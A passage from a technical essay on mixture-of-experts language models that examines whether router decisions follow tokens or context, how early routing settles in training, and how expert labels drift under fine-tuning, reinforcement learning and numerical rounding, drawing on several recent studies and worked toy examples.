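RouterInterp describes the router with features that a second network learned and a language model interpreted. Two studies give good reasons to distrust such features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained ones 0.90. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights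 often got automatic interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained transformers.

These results weaken any argument that relies on the features having convincing names. They affect the scores for the descriptions less, because Lasy and colleagues tested the descriptions against the router's actual choices on new text, and a meaningless feature would normally lead to a worse description and a lower score. The cluster test has no such check. It depends entirely on the names, so badly chosen features would scatter across clusters even if the experts were coherent.

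Lasy and colleagues support their choice of SAE features by comparing them with the individual coordinates of the hidden state. With 128 active values per token in both cases, SAE features predicted routing better at four of the five layers tested in gpt-oss-20b. However, the SAE has 131,072 features, while the hidden state has only 2,880 coordinates. The larger set gives the regression more weights to fit, and knowing which features are active provides more information. An SAE of the same size with random directions would be a stronger baseline, both for this prediction and for the written descriptions.

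The SAEs also take the hidden state from before the layer's attention block, while the router reads it afterwards, when attention has added information from other tokens. The sum at the start of this section would hold for features of the router's own input, but for the features that Lasy and colleagues used, it leaves out whatever attention adds at that layer. Some of what their descriptions miss may therefore be information that was not in the SAE's input.

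Even an accurate description would only predict the selection, in Shmueli's sense, and would not establish what causes it. A more direct test of the cause would be to remove the feature for "bruised" from the hidden state and run the router again. If the router then stopped selecting Expert 2 for that word, the feature would have a causal role in the choice. RouterInterp estimates the effect of such a removal from a gradient, but the four-expert example shows that this estimate can incorrectly predict whether the expert still runs.

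## Does the router only look up the token, and how early does it settle?

RouterInterp describes each expert in a paragraph because the same token can go to different experts in different contexts. If context made no difference, a table with one row per token in the vocabulary would fully describe the router, and anyone could build it by counting where each token goes. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) concluded in *OpenMoE* that routing is close to such a table, and that it settles early in training and barely changes afterwards. Later work supports the second conclusion more strongly than the first.

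### Tokens and experts in OpenMoE

The main model in the open OpenMoE family has about 8 billion parameters, 32 experts in each MoE layer and top-2 routing. Xue and colleagues plotted which experts it used for different kinds of text and found little division by topic. It used the experts in nearly equal proportions for books, code and web pages, although it used expert 21 slightly more for code. Expert use differed more clearly between natural languages. For example, the model relied on experts 5 and 16 for both simplified and traditional Chinese.

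Xue and colleagues found the sharpest differences when they sorted the text by token ID, the number that identifies a token in the vocabulary. The token "ed" ends both "preferred" and "led", and "an" occurs in both "an apple" and "another", but each token went to the same few experts regardless of context. They call this context-independent specialisation and conclude that the router decides by token ID, not meaning.

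This would explain the experts that seemed to prefer code or mathematics. Expert 21 receives many equals signs, line breaks and instances of "and", which are common in both kinds of text. The label "code expert" would then describe where the expert's tokens come from rather than why the router sends them there. Other experts receive tokens with similar grammatical roles, such as expert 31, whose top tokens include "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30, whose top tokens include "have", "has" and "had".

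The same lists contradict the strictest form of the claim, that a token always goes to the same experts. With top-2 routing, such a token could appear on at most two lists. "Ed" is on two, for experts 30 and 31. But the line break is on at least three of the five lists the paper prints, so line breaks can't all go to the same two experts. Xue and colleagues also found that expert use varied with a token's position in the text, which a table of token IDs would not predict.

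These plots all come from the third MoE layer, because Xue and colleagues saw no significant differences between layers. Only every sixth layer of the 8-billion-parameter model is an MoE layer, so the third one is somewhere between the 13th and 18th transformer layers. By then, at least a dozen attention layers could have mixed in information from other tokens. This makes the result more surprising than it would be in an early layer, where the hidden state is still close to the token's starting vector.

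Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in a DeepSeek-MoE model but not in Mixtral. They suggest that Mixtral differs because its developers probably built it from a dense model. Its experts would then have started out alike, and its hidden states would already have reflected meaning when the router began to learn. If this is right, whether a router follows tokens depends on what the hidden states contain while it is learning, and is not inherent in MoE routing. They did not test the idea, but they propose doing so by training a dense model on about 20% of the data and then converting it to an MoE.

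### Unchanged preferences across checkpoints

Xue and colleagues compared the experts that "ed" and "an" used at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to find out when the router learned its preferences. The preferences overlapped almost completely across checkpoints, even though the training data and task both changed after 780 billion tokens. The share of code fell from 52.25% to 15 or 20% (the paper gives both figures), and ordinary next-token prediction replaced a mixture of tasks that included filling in masked stretches of text. Instruction tuning also did little to change how often experts ran over capacity.

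They propose that a feedback loop causes this. Once an expert has seen a token many times, sending it to an expert that hasn't would sharply raise the loss, so training would push the token back to the first. They infer that the router probably learns its preferences around the warm-up phase, at the very start of training.

Neither the loop nor the timing has direct support. Xue and colleagues did not measure the loss after sending tokens to other experts. The five checkpoints they released are 200 billion tokens apart, so even the earliest comes after about 18% of training. The plots also cover only two tokens and show averages, which could stay the same even if individual occurrences of a token moved between experts.

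### The same token in different contexts

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, compared routing for individual occurrences of tokens. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts per layer, write 851 versions of a C sorting function from one prompt. Some versions compile to identical instructions and differ almost entirely in comments and blank lines, while others also differ in their code. Hayashi and colleagues matched positions in pairs of programs and measured the Jaccard overlap between the sets of experts selected there. Two randomly chosen sets would have an overlap of about 0.016.

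| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.103 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.118 |
| Mean of all 40 layers | 0.649 | 0.483 | 0.175 |

If the router only looked up the token, both same-token columns would be 1.00. Layer 0 comes closest but falls short because its router runs after the attention block, so its input already includes some context. Two occurrences of the same token in different programs share roughly 6.6 of their 8 experts at layer 0 and about 4.8 at layer 26.

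Hayashi and colleagues conclude that token identity dominates in the early layers and context in the middle ones. Their figures support the claim about early layers, but in the middle layers the overlap for the same token is still more than twice that for different tokens, so the token remains a strong influence there.

Some of the overlap for different tokens comes from experts that this model uses for C code in general, rather than from the context of the two positions. Hayashi and colleagues describe the value at layer 14 as 14 times chance, but this overstates the overlap because the baseline assumes that all experts are used equally often. On these programs, one expert at layer 14 ran at 67% of positions and another never ran. Two unrelated positions would both use the first about 45% of the time.

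Pairs of programs that start the same and then diverge give clearer evidence that the router uses context. In 20 such pairs, the overlap at positions with the same token fell from 0.578 just after the split to 0.294 after 200 steps. If routing depended only on the token, the overlap would not change with distance from the split. The later figure rests on few cases, because by then the two programs had the same token at only about 2% of positions.

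Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test on gpt-oss-20b. They put the word "apple" in everyday and coding contexts, and a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. The experts selected in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. One word and one sentence can only illustrate the point, but the result agrees with the Qwen figures, and the test used a different model and ordinary language.

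Too little training is unlikely to be the whole reason OpenMoE's router ignored context, though Wang and colleagues believe it was the cause. OpenMoE was weak, scoring about 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. But Xue and colleagues found the same token preferences in DeepSeek-MoE, and Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, measured 45.5% on the same exam for a DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model, against 27.4% for OpenMoE.

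Much of the disagreement may come from the studies measuring different things. Xue and colleagues asked whether a token favours certain experts on average, and Hayashi and colleagues asked whether two occurrences of a token get the same expert set. If the occurrences of "ed" usually share five of their eight experts, a bar chart will show a strong preference for a few experts, even though the other three can still depend on context.

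### Holding the output token fixed

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, recorded the selected experts and their routing weights at every layer as the model produced a particular token. When a Qwen model produced the token that ends its reply, the routes still clustered by the mathematics problem it had been solving, with less than 5% mixing between problems. When a gpt-oss model produced the markers that open its final answer, the routes separated by reasoning effort setting (low, medium or high), with less than 1% mixing.

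This doesn't directly test OpenMoE's claim about input tokens, because when the model predicts a token, the router processes the token before it, which may differ between replies. The gpt-oss test comes closer, because the final answer opens with a fixed series of three markers. When the model predicts the second or third marker, its input is always the marker before, so both the input token and the predicted token are fixed.

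Clustering also shows only that the routes differ consistently, not that they differ a lot. Two routes can share most of their experts and still fall into separate clusters if a few layers reliably differ. Chen and colleagues' findings rule out a router that depends only on the token, but not one that depends mostly on it.

### How well a token table could predict

The token lists that Lasy and colleagues tested predicted experts only slightly better than always answering "active". But such a list is a weak version of a lookup table, because it covers only a hundred tokens, a small part of the vocabulary, and doesn't record how often each one goes to the expert.

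The Qwen overlaps give a rough idea of what a full table could do. For a given token, let $p_i$ be the share of its occurrences for which the router selects expert $i$. These shares add up to $k$. Two random occurrences of the token have on average

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

experts in common. A table that lists the token's $k$ most frequent experts gets on average

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_i$$

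experts right, and this is never smaller than the other sum. Suppose the router in the four-expert example sends "an" to {A, B} 80% of the time and to {A, C} 20% of the time. Two occurrences then share 1 + 0.64 + 0.04 = 1.68 experts on average, and a table with the entry {A, B} gets 1.8 of 2 right.

Occurrences of a token in different Qwen programs shared about five of eight experts on average, so a lookup table built from those programs should predict about five or more correctly. That is far more than the 0.25 expected by chance, but it leaves up to three experts per token unexplained. The programs are all responses to the same prompt, and a table for ordinary text would probably do worse because the contexts vary more.

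A token table would also fail for some of the experts with the clearest labels. For example, OLMoE's experts for LaTeX brackets and role-playing games receive nearly the same mix of tokens as their layers do overall.

### Routes can reveal a token without depending only on it

According to Hayashi and colleagues, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, reconstructed input tokens from expert selections alone and got 91.2% right on the first guess. This is weaker support for the token table than it first appears, because predicting the token from its route is a different task from predicting the route from the token, and one can be easy when the other is hard.

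Suppose the router sends "an" to {A, B} in half of its contexts and to {A, C} in the other half, and sends "ed" to {B, D} or {C, D} equally often. Anyone who sees {A, C} knows that the token was "an". Anyone who knows only that the token is "an" has an even chance of guessing the expert set. In the language of information theory, the uncertainty that remains is

$$H(\text{token} \mid \text{set}) = 0 \text{ bits}, \qquad H(\text{set} \mid \text{token}) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

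A real model has more than enough possible expert sets to give each token its own. A single layer that selects 8 of 64 experts has about 4.4 billion possible sets. Even with OpenMoE's large vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, that is more than 17,000 sets per token. Selections from many layers make tokens still easier to tell apart.

The 91.2% result therefore does not settle whether routing depends on context. Perfect reconstruction would be possible if a fixed table gave each token its own combination of experts, or if a router gave each token thousands of combinations, as long as no two tokens shared one. Recovering a word is also not the same as recovering its meaning in a sentence, although Hayashi and colleagues read the result as confirmation that routes carry rich semantic content. The result also matters for privacy because, as Wang and colleagues note, someone who can observe which experts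 run may be able to learn what a user typed.

### Router saturation

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a measure that replaces OpenMoE's overlapping plots with a number. Router saturation is the average share of a token's experts at some checkpoint that match those at the final checkpoint:

$$\text{saturation}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\big|S_n^{(t)} \cap S_n^{(T)}\big|}{k}$$

Here $S_n^{(t)}$ is the expert set of token $n$ at checkpoint $t$, $T$ is the final checkpoint, and $N$ is the number of tokens in a fixed sample of text. A token that goes to experts {A, C} at an early checkpoint and to {A, B} at the final checkpoint contributes 50%.

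Random selection would give OLMoE a saturation of 8/64, or 12.5%. The table compares OLMoE's saturation with that of the largest model in *FLAME-MoE* (Kang, Yu and Xiong, 2025) and two small models in *On DeepSeekMoE* (Nguyen, Doan and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Length of training | Checkpoint | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 5.1 trillion tokens | 20 billion tokens | up to about 60% |
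| OLMoE-1B-7B | 5.1 trillion tokens | 40% of training | up to about 80% |
| FLAME-MoE-1.7B-10.3B | 23 billion tokens | halfway | over 70% in most layers |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 158 and 679 million parameters | 6.5 and 26 billion tokens | 5% of training | up to about 60% |

Muennighoff and colleagues describe their first checkpoint as 1% of training, but 20 billion tokens is closer to 0.4%, so the router settled even earlier than they suggest. Their conclusion that the model "already uses the same 8 experts" as at the end is still too strong. They report saturation of "up to" 60%, which means that just under five of the eight experts match in the highest layer and fewer match in others. One of the eight would match by chance. Even from 40% of training onwards, at least a fifth of the choices still changed.

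What counts as "early" depends on the length of the training run. FLAME-MoE's entire run was 23 billion tokens, barely more than OLMoE had seen by its first measured checkpoint. Saturation reaches 100% at the end of every run by definition, because the final checkpoint is compared with itself. If OLMoE's training had stopped at 20 billion tokens, its router would have looked completely settled, yet two fifths or more of its choices still differed from those it would make after 5.1 trillion. High saturation late in a short run therefore does not show that the router's choices would stay the same if training continued.

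The studies' results also differ for the top-ranked expert. In OLMoE, the top-ranked expert settled more slowly than the set of eight, perhaps because two experts can swap ranks without either leaving the set. In FLAME-MoE, agreement was higher for smaller sets. This matters for explanations that name only the top-ranked expert, because in OLMoE that choice is less stable than the saturation for all eight experts suggests.

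How fast a router settles depends partly on its design. Nguyen and colleagues compared the usual softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each expert's score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other experts, before rescaling. Sigmoid routers settled noticeably faster and changed fewer choices between consecutive checkpoints. Neither function changes the ranking of a given set of scores, so the difference must come from how the router learns.

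Associations between tokens and experts may keep strengthening after most choices have settled. For each expert in FLAME-MoE's last layer, Kang and colleagues took the two tokens it handled most consistently at the end of training and traced them back through training. The share of each token's occurrences that went to the expert had generally risen throughout. Part of this rise comes from how the tokens were selected, because tokens chosen for having the highest final shares will tend to have had lower shares earlier, even if the average token's association did not change.

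### Do the layers that follow tokens most settle first?

The layers whose routing follows tokens most closely seem to settle last. This counts against the simple explanation that routing settles early because it follows tokens, since those layers should then settle first. Hayashi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that the token influences routing most in the first layer. Muennighoff and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues found that this layer settles much more slowly than the others. In FLAME-MoE, deeper layers also generally settled faster than shallower ones. However, the results on token influence and on settling come from different models.

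Muennighoff and colleagues measured both properties in OLMoE. To measure how closely routing follows tokens, they used vocabulary specialisation, the share of a token's occurrences for which a given expert has the highest score. Like saturation, it was higher in later layers, which seems to contradict the Qwen figures, where the overlap for the same token was highest in layer 0. However, vocabulary specialisation counts only the top expert, while the Qwen overlap compares whole expert sets. The OLMoE result also depends on which token is counted. In later layers, routing followed the token the model was about to predict more closely than the token it had just received.

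The idea could therefore still hold in a revised form, in which routing in the first layers follows the input token and settles slowly, while routing in the last layers follows the upcoming token and settles quickly. Saturation figures alone can't test this, because they don't separate tokens with an obvious successor from tokens with many plausible ones. Measuring saturation separately for each kind would be a first step.

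It remains unclear why the first layer is slow to settle. Muennighoff and colleagues connect this with an earlier observation that the first layer also takes longest to spread tokens evenly over its experts, but they don't explain the cause. In measurements by Nguyen and colleagues, the first layer changed only slightly more of its choices between one checkpoint and the next than other layers did, yet it ended up much further from where it had been. This may be because the first layer's choices drift steadily in one direction, while many changes in later layers are swaps between nearly tied experts that later reverse.

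### Is an expert's role an accident of training?

Early settling suggests that an expert may have its role because of what happened in the first few thousand training steps. It is certainly accidental that B rather than C is the expert for "ed", because swapping the two experts along with their router rows gives exactly the same model. It is harder to tell whether the grouping of tokens is accidental too. A second training run might put "can", "will" and "would" together again, or it might divide the vocabulary differently.

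There are good reasons to think early accidents can become permanent. The prediction loss gives no signal about experts the router didn't select, and geometric coupling ties an expert's router row to the tokens it has processed. In the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues, the router's starting values largely determined which features each expert represented cleanly. In OpenMoE's full-sized training run, "ed" and "an" kept their experts when the data and the task changed. A router that could reorganise freely might have divided the tokens differently once the data contained much less code.

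Saturation measures only whether a grouping of tokens persists, and a grouping can persist for two reasons. It may have arisen by chance and then become fixed, or it may suit the structure of language so well that every training run reaches it quickly and keeps it. Telling these apart requires more than one training run, however closely spaced the checkpoints are. Researchers would have to train the same model several times from different starting values, match up the experts as well as possible, and compare which tokens they group together.

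An expert's computation can also keep changing after the routing has settled. OLMoE trained on another five trillion tokens after the first measured checkpoint, and its experts' weights went on changing. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that even the routing weights can still change at 100% saturation. Training history may explain why B receives "ed", but what B learned to do with it over those five trillion tokens needs a separate explanation.

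### If the router were a table

Xue and colleagues were confident enough in their finding to suggest removing the trainable router after the warm-up phase. The simplest replacement would be a fixed table from tokens to experts. If a layer always sent "ed" to experts A and B, and "an" to A and C, the table would completely explain the selection. Anyone with the table could predict without error which experts each token would go to, and how the selection would change if one token replaced another.

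Expert B would still receive the whole hidden state. When "ed" comes from "preferred", the hidden state contains different information about the word and the sentence than when it comes from "led", so B's output $E_B(h)$ can differ too. B might mark the past tense, help complete a familiar phrase, or do one or the other depending on the context, and the table records none of this.

The table may also be hard to summarise. If someone filled it in at random, the only accurate description of when B runs would be a list of unrelated tokens. B would have to learn whatever those tokens required, and it might have no single function. So even when we know exactly how experts are selected, we may not be able to describe what each expert does.

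In such a model, a reader would learn from "expert B fired" only that the token was one of those assigned to B, which the text already shows. Any further explanation would have to come from what B computes. In real models, the router is not a table, so the name of the expert can carry more information. If two occurrences of "an" go to different experts, something in their contexts must have changed the routing.

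## Do expert labels survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model on example conversations before releasing it. Many then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Labels given to experts before this training may not hold afterwards. Routes settle early in pretraining, which is some reason to expect the labels to survive, but an expert can still change what it does with the tokens it receives.

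A label such as "B handles chemical formulas" means that B runs on formulas and does something particular with them. Four changes can make it false. The table shows them in the four-expert layer with $h = (2, 1, 0)$, where B scores 1.90 and C scores 1.88.

| What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The router's weights | The middle number in C's row rises from 1.08 to 1.11 | C scores 1.91 and replaces B |
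| The hidden state | $h$ becomes (2, 1.2, 0) | C scores 2.096, B scores 2.080, and C replaces B |
| The expert's own weights | Training alters B's matrices | B still runs, but its output differs |
| Rounding | A computer keeps one decimal place | B and C both score 1.9, and a tie-break decides |

Routing drift is a change in which experts the router selects for the same input after further training. Changes in the router or in the hidden states can cause it. A change in an expert's own weights does not appear in the list of selected experts, so someone who checks only that list will miss it. Rounding can also change which experts the router selects, even without training.

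### A frozen router can still change its routes

An obvious way to protect the labels is to freeze the router's weights during fine-tuning. But if training changes the earlier layers, the router receives a different hidden state. With $h = (2, 1.2, 0)$ and the original router rows, the scores are

$$s_B = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1.2 = 2.080, \qquad s_C = 0.4 \times 2 + 1.08 \times 1.2 = 2.096$$

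B's score rises from 1.90 to 2.080, but B still loses its place because C's score rises more. Routes can therefore change even when the router is frozen. To guarantee the same routes in every layer by freezing weights, a developer would have to freeze the whole model except the last layer's experts and the output matrix.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried freezing the router during RL to reduce fluctuations in expert selection. They found the results unsatisfactory and concluded that a frozen router makes the model less adaptable. The selections could also have kept fluctuating even with the router frozen.

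Measurements from an audio model show how far hidden states can move compared with the router. In *Audio-DeepThinker*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used RL to teach Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 48 layers of 128 experts, to reason about sound. They compared weights before and after each of two training stages, measuring the change in each component relative to its size. The approximate values for the first stage are below.

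| Component | Layer 0 | Layer 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 0.0003 | 0.0018 |
| Experts | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |

The router's weights moved about three times as much as the experts' weights at layer 45, but at layer 0 the experts' weights moved nearly four times as much as the router's. The pattern was similar in the second stage. He and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model new ways of routing tokens and left the experts' knowledge largely unchanged.

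That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the size of a weight change doesn't determine how much the routing changes. A router row can change without altering which experts are selected, but even a tiny change can alter many selections if the experts' scores are nearly tied. A small change in an expert's weights may also change its output substantially.

The hidden-state measurements in the same study suggest a different source of rerouting. On the same input, the cosine distance between the hidden states before and after the first stage was about 0.040 at layer 40 and 0.061 at layer 47. Two vectors of equal length at a cosine distance $d$ differ by $\sqrt{2d}$ times that length, so a distance of 0.040 is a shift of about 28%. The router's weights at layer 45 moved by 0.18%. For small changes, an expert's score changes by approximately

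$$\Delta s_i \approx \Delta r_i \cdot h + r_i \cdot \Delta h$$

where the first term comes from the router and the second from the hidden state. The largest possible value of the second term is about 150 times that of the first. The actual difference could be much smaller, since most directions in the hidden state are router-blind. Even so, changes in the hidden states may have caused most of whatever rerouting took place, and freezing the router would not have stopped that.

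### Indirect evidence for stable routes

The OpenMoE paper compares how many tokens the model drops before and after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with suitable answers. Each expert can take a limited number of tokens, and the layer drops any more that the router sends there. Few tokens were dropped on ordinary pretraining text, but a large share were dropped on instruction data, especially towards the end of a sequence, apparently because the router had learned to spread a different kind of text evenly across the experts.

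The developers thought instruction tuning might solve the problem by exposing the router to such data. It made no significant difference, which they took as a sign that the routes had become fixed early in pretraining.

The number of dropped tokens is a poor measure of whether routes stayed the same, because it depends only on how many tokens each expert receives. If fine-tuning made B and C swap all their tokens, the layer would drop as many as before, but both experts' labels would be false. The comparison shows that instruction tuning did not spread the load much more evenly, but not whether the same tokens still went to the same experts.

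Routing for the tokens "ed" and "an" stayed steady when OpenMoE's data and objective changed partway through training. This is more direct evidence for stability, though it covers only two tokens.

### After one update

Most measurements of routing drift come from engineers trying to keep RL from failing. They usually take a batch of answers that the model has written and use it for one or more updates. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model. The training algorithm corrects for this with a ratio for each token $y_t$:

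$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the old and current versions give the token in its context. Common algorithms ignore or limit the update when the ratio is too far from one. In an MoE model, a small update can change which experts process the token and make the ratio jump, so the correction becomes unreliable.

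*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that about 10% of the activated experts differed after each update when the old and new versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base processed the same answer. The model selects 8 experts per token in each of 48 layers, 384 in total, so an update replaced around 38 of them. These changes could keep training from converging with GRPO, an algorithm that judges each answer against other answers to the same question.

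Measuring how many of the original selections remain at the end of training requires comparing the final model with the starting model, because a 10% change between neighbouring versions is consistent with very different outcomes. If each update replaced a random 10% of selections and none of the old experts returned, only about a tenth of the original selections would remain after 22 updates, since $0.9^{22} \approx 0.10$, and the old labels would be nearly useless. If the same nearly tied experts kept changing places, the final model could still share about 90% of its selections with the original, and the old labels would be mostly intact.

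Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AME-TS*, made such a comparison for models that forecast time series. They fine-tuned the models on Walmart sales data and tracked the top-ranked expert for each token in a fixed set of 1,000 series. In a standard MoE model, agreement with the starting checkpoint fell from about 0.73 to about 0.40. Agreement is 1 by definition before fine-tuning, so routing had presumably already drifted by the first measurement.

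Their own model had learned in pretraining to associate experts with properties such as trend and seasonality. Its agreement fell only from about 0.90 to 0.84, even when fine-tuning no longer encouraged the association. This suggests that drift depends partly on how pretraining organised the experts. The result is only suggestive for language models, because the models tested process sales figures and the measure covers only the top-ranked expert for each token, which can fall to second place and still run.

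### The same weights can select different experts

Some expert swaps happen between two runs of exactly the same model. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the software, hardware or batch size. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each addition rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A dense model's output usually shifts only a little, but a tiny difference can make an MoE router choose a different expert.

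Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured these numerical flips in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. RL systems typically generate answers with one program, the inference engine, and compute updates with another, the training engine. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference engine, then ran the same text through the training engine with the same weights. The expert set differed in about 10% of routing decisions, counting one decision per token in each layer. For 94% of tokens, the set differed in at least one layer.

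The 94% is high largely because each token passes through 48 routers. If each router had an independent 10% chance of differing, more than 99% of tokens would have a difference somewhere. The actual figure is slightly lower, so the differences must be somewhat concentrated on certain tokens.

Ma and colleagues' 10% is the share of routers whose choices differed at all, while the 10% in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* is the share of selected experts that differed. If a differing router usually swaps one expert out of eight, numerical noise changes only about 1.3% of the selected experts. An RL update then changes several times as many, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain the drift. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the model and may have used different software.

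To see whether the swaps affect the output, Ma and colleagues compared the two engines' probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. They estimated it at about 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for a dense model, Qwen3-8B. When they made the training engine use the experts that the inference engine had selected, the MoE model's divergence fell to 0.00075. Differences in expert choice therefore caused about half of the MoE model's divergence, and nearly all of its excess over the dense model's.

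These flips can make an explanation of a particular answer wrong. Suppose a researcher saves the text of an answer and later runs it through the model with other software to see which experts were active. For most tokens, at least one expert will differ from those that ran when the model wrote the answer, so B may fire in the later run even though it didn't in the original. The safest remedy is to record the experts during generation.

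RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for this kind of training, puts the size of such a record at about 60 megabytes for a 32,000-token answer from a model with 60 layers and 8 experts per token. That is manageable for a few answers under study, but storing a record for every answer in a large training run would take a lot of space.

A label for an expert's general role is less vulnerable to these flips, because they mostly affect experts near the cut-off and the tokens an expert gains and loses through rounding should roughly balance. The label may predict B's selection about equally well in either engine, even though B runs on slightly different tokens in each.

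### Routing replay, penalties and filters

Engineers have developed several ways to limit the damage that routing changes do to RL, but none of them controls whether expert labels survive.

Routing replay records which experts ran and reuses them when computing an update. In the version by Ma and colleagues, the training engine takes the expert set from the inference engine but calculates the routing weights from its own scores. Suppose the inference engine selected {A, B}, while the training engine has $h = (2, 1.2, 0)$ and would select {A, C}. With replay, the training engine runs A and B instead, and their current scores of 3.00 and 2.08 give weights of about 0.72 and 0.28. The update then trains A and B, which were used to generate the answer, and not C.

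Replay may help an expert keep its role by training it on the tokens it actually handled. But it does not keep the routes fixed after the update, because the model uses its ordinary router for the next batch of answers. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, point out that replay therefore optimises a somewhat different model from the one that will run. They still found replay necessary for stable training of a 30-billion-parameter MoE model when each batch of answers was used for several updates. With one update per batch, a simpler correction for mismatched probabilities was the most stable method.

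Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that replay restricted exploration and hurt performance. They introduced a penalty that gives tokens less weight in training when their routing has shifted. For each expert that the old version selected, the method compares the old routing probability $p$ with the new one $p'$. Averaged over the selected experts and the layers, the token's weight is multiplied by

$$\gamma = \exp\!\left(-\,\text{average of } \lvert \log p' - \log p \rvert\right)$$

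The factor is 1 if the probabilities have not changed, and a minimum value keeps it from getting too close to zero. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method averaged 77.1%, compared with 76.4% for each of the two best alternatives.

The penalty responds to changes in the experts' probabilities, which can be small even when the selection changes. When $h$ moves from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1.2, 0), A's probability among all four experts falls from 0.600 to 0.552 and B's rises from 0.200 to 0.220. C replaces B, but the factor is about 0.91, so the token keeps most of its weight. A larger change in probability that left A and B selected would reduce the factor further without making either expert's label wrong about when it runs.

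Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, leave the routes alone and discard the answers whose routing has changed most. For each layer $l$, they compute the share $u_l(i)$ of an answer's expert selections that goes to expert $i$, once during generation and once during training. The drift score is half the total difference between these shares, averaged over $L$ layers:

$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| u_l^{\text{gen}}(i) - u_l^{\text{train}}(i) \right|$$

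Before each update, they drop the 8% of answers with the highest scores among answers of similar length. When each batch of 2,048 answers was divided into 16 updates, adding the filter raised the best accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 70.6% to 77.0%. When the whole batch was used for one update, accuracy was slightly lower with the filter (78.5%) than without it (80.0%). The filter seems more useful when the answers come from an older version of the model, as one would expect if routing drift grows over successive updates.

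The drift score can be low even when individual tokens have changed experts. Suppose one token's expert set changes from {A, B} to {A, C} while another's changes from {A, C} to {A, B}. The answer uses each expert as often as before, so the score is zero, but B now processes a different token. If B's label describes the token it lost, the label is now wrong, and the score doesn't reflect this. Jin and colleagues designed the score to select answers for training, and it may do that well without measuring whether an expert has kept its role.

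### When the expert itself changes

An expert can also lose its old function while receiving the same tokens. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in a model that answers questions about images. They added small trainable experts to a frozen model and trained them on eight tasks in sequence, saving the router and the experts after each task. They then ran Task 1's test questions through the later saved versions. As training progressed, the choice of experts for these questions differed more and more from the original.

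To test whether routing alone caused the loss of accuracy on Task 1, Xie and colleagues froze the experts from each later stage and retrained only the router on Task 1. Retraining did not restore most of the original accuracy, as it should have if the experts had kept their old abilities. The recovered accuracy also fell as training went on, with especially large drops after Task 2 and Task 5. The experts themselves had therefore lost some of what Task 1 needed, which Xie and colleagues call expert drift.

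Retraining the router is useful because it separates two causes of failure that otherwise look the same. However, the size of the effect may be different for the experts in a pretrained language model. Xie and colleagues used small modules that had no role before Task 1, and the model had to learn each new task largely by changing them. A pretrained expert has far more parameters and has learned from trillions of tokens, so brief fine-tuning might change it less.

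Accuracy is also a broad measure of an expert's function. An expert that used to locate objects in images might still do so while a different expert causes the errors. Researchers would have to examine an expert directly to conclude that its label has become false.

### How to test old labels on a tuned model

The goal of the RL studies is stable training and a model that scores well, which does not require testing the labels. For that goal, a change of expert matters if it distorts the probability ratio or sends the update to the wrong parameters, whether or not the expert now serves a different concept. Two different expert sets can also produce the same output, so a swap may not hurt the model's performance even though the replaced expert's label no longer applies.

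A direct test would run the same text through the original and tuned models, using the same software for both. The share of each token's experts that stay the same would measure the overall drift, and running the original model again with different software would give a baseline for numerical noise. The text must be fixed because a tuned model writes differently. If RL makes a model write more LaTeX, an expert for closing LaTeX brackets will run more often on the model's own answers, even though its label is still correct.

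To find the cause of the drift, researchers could apply each version of the router to each version of the hidden states:

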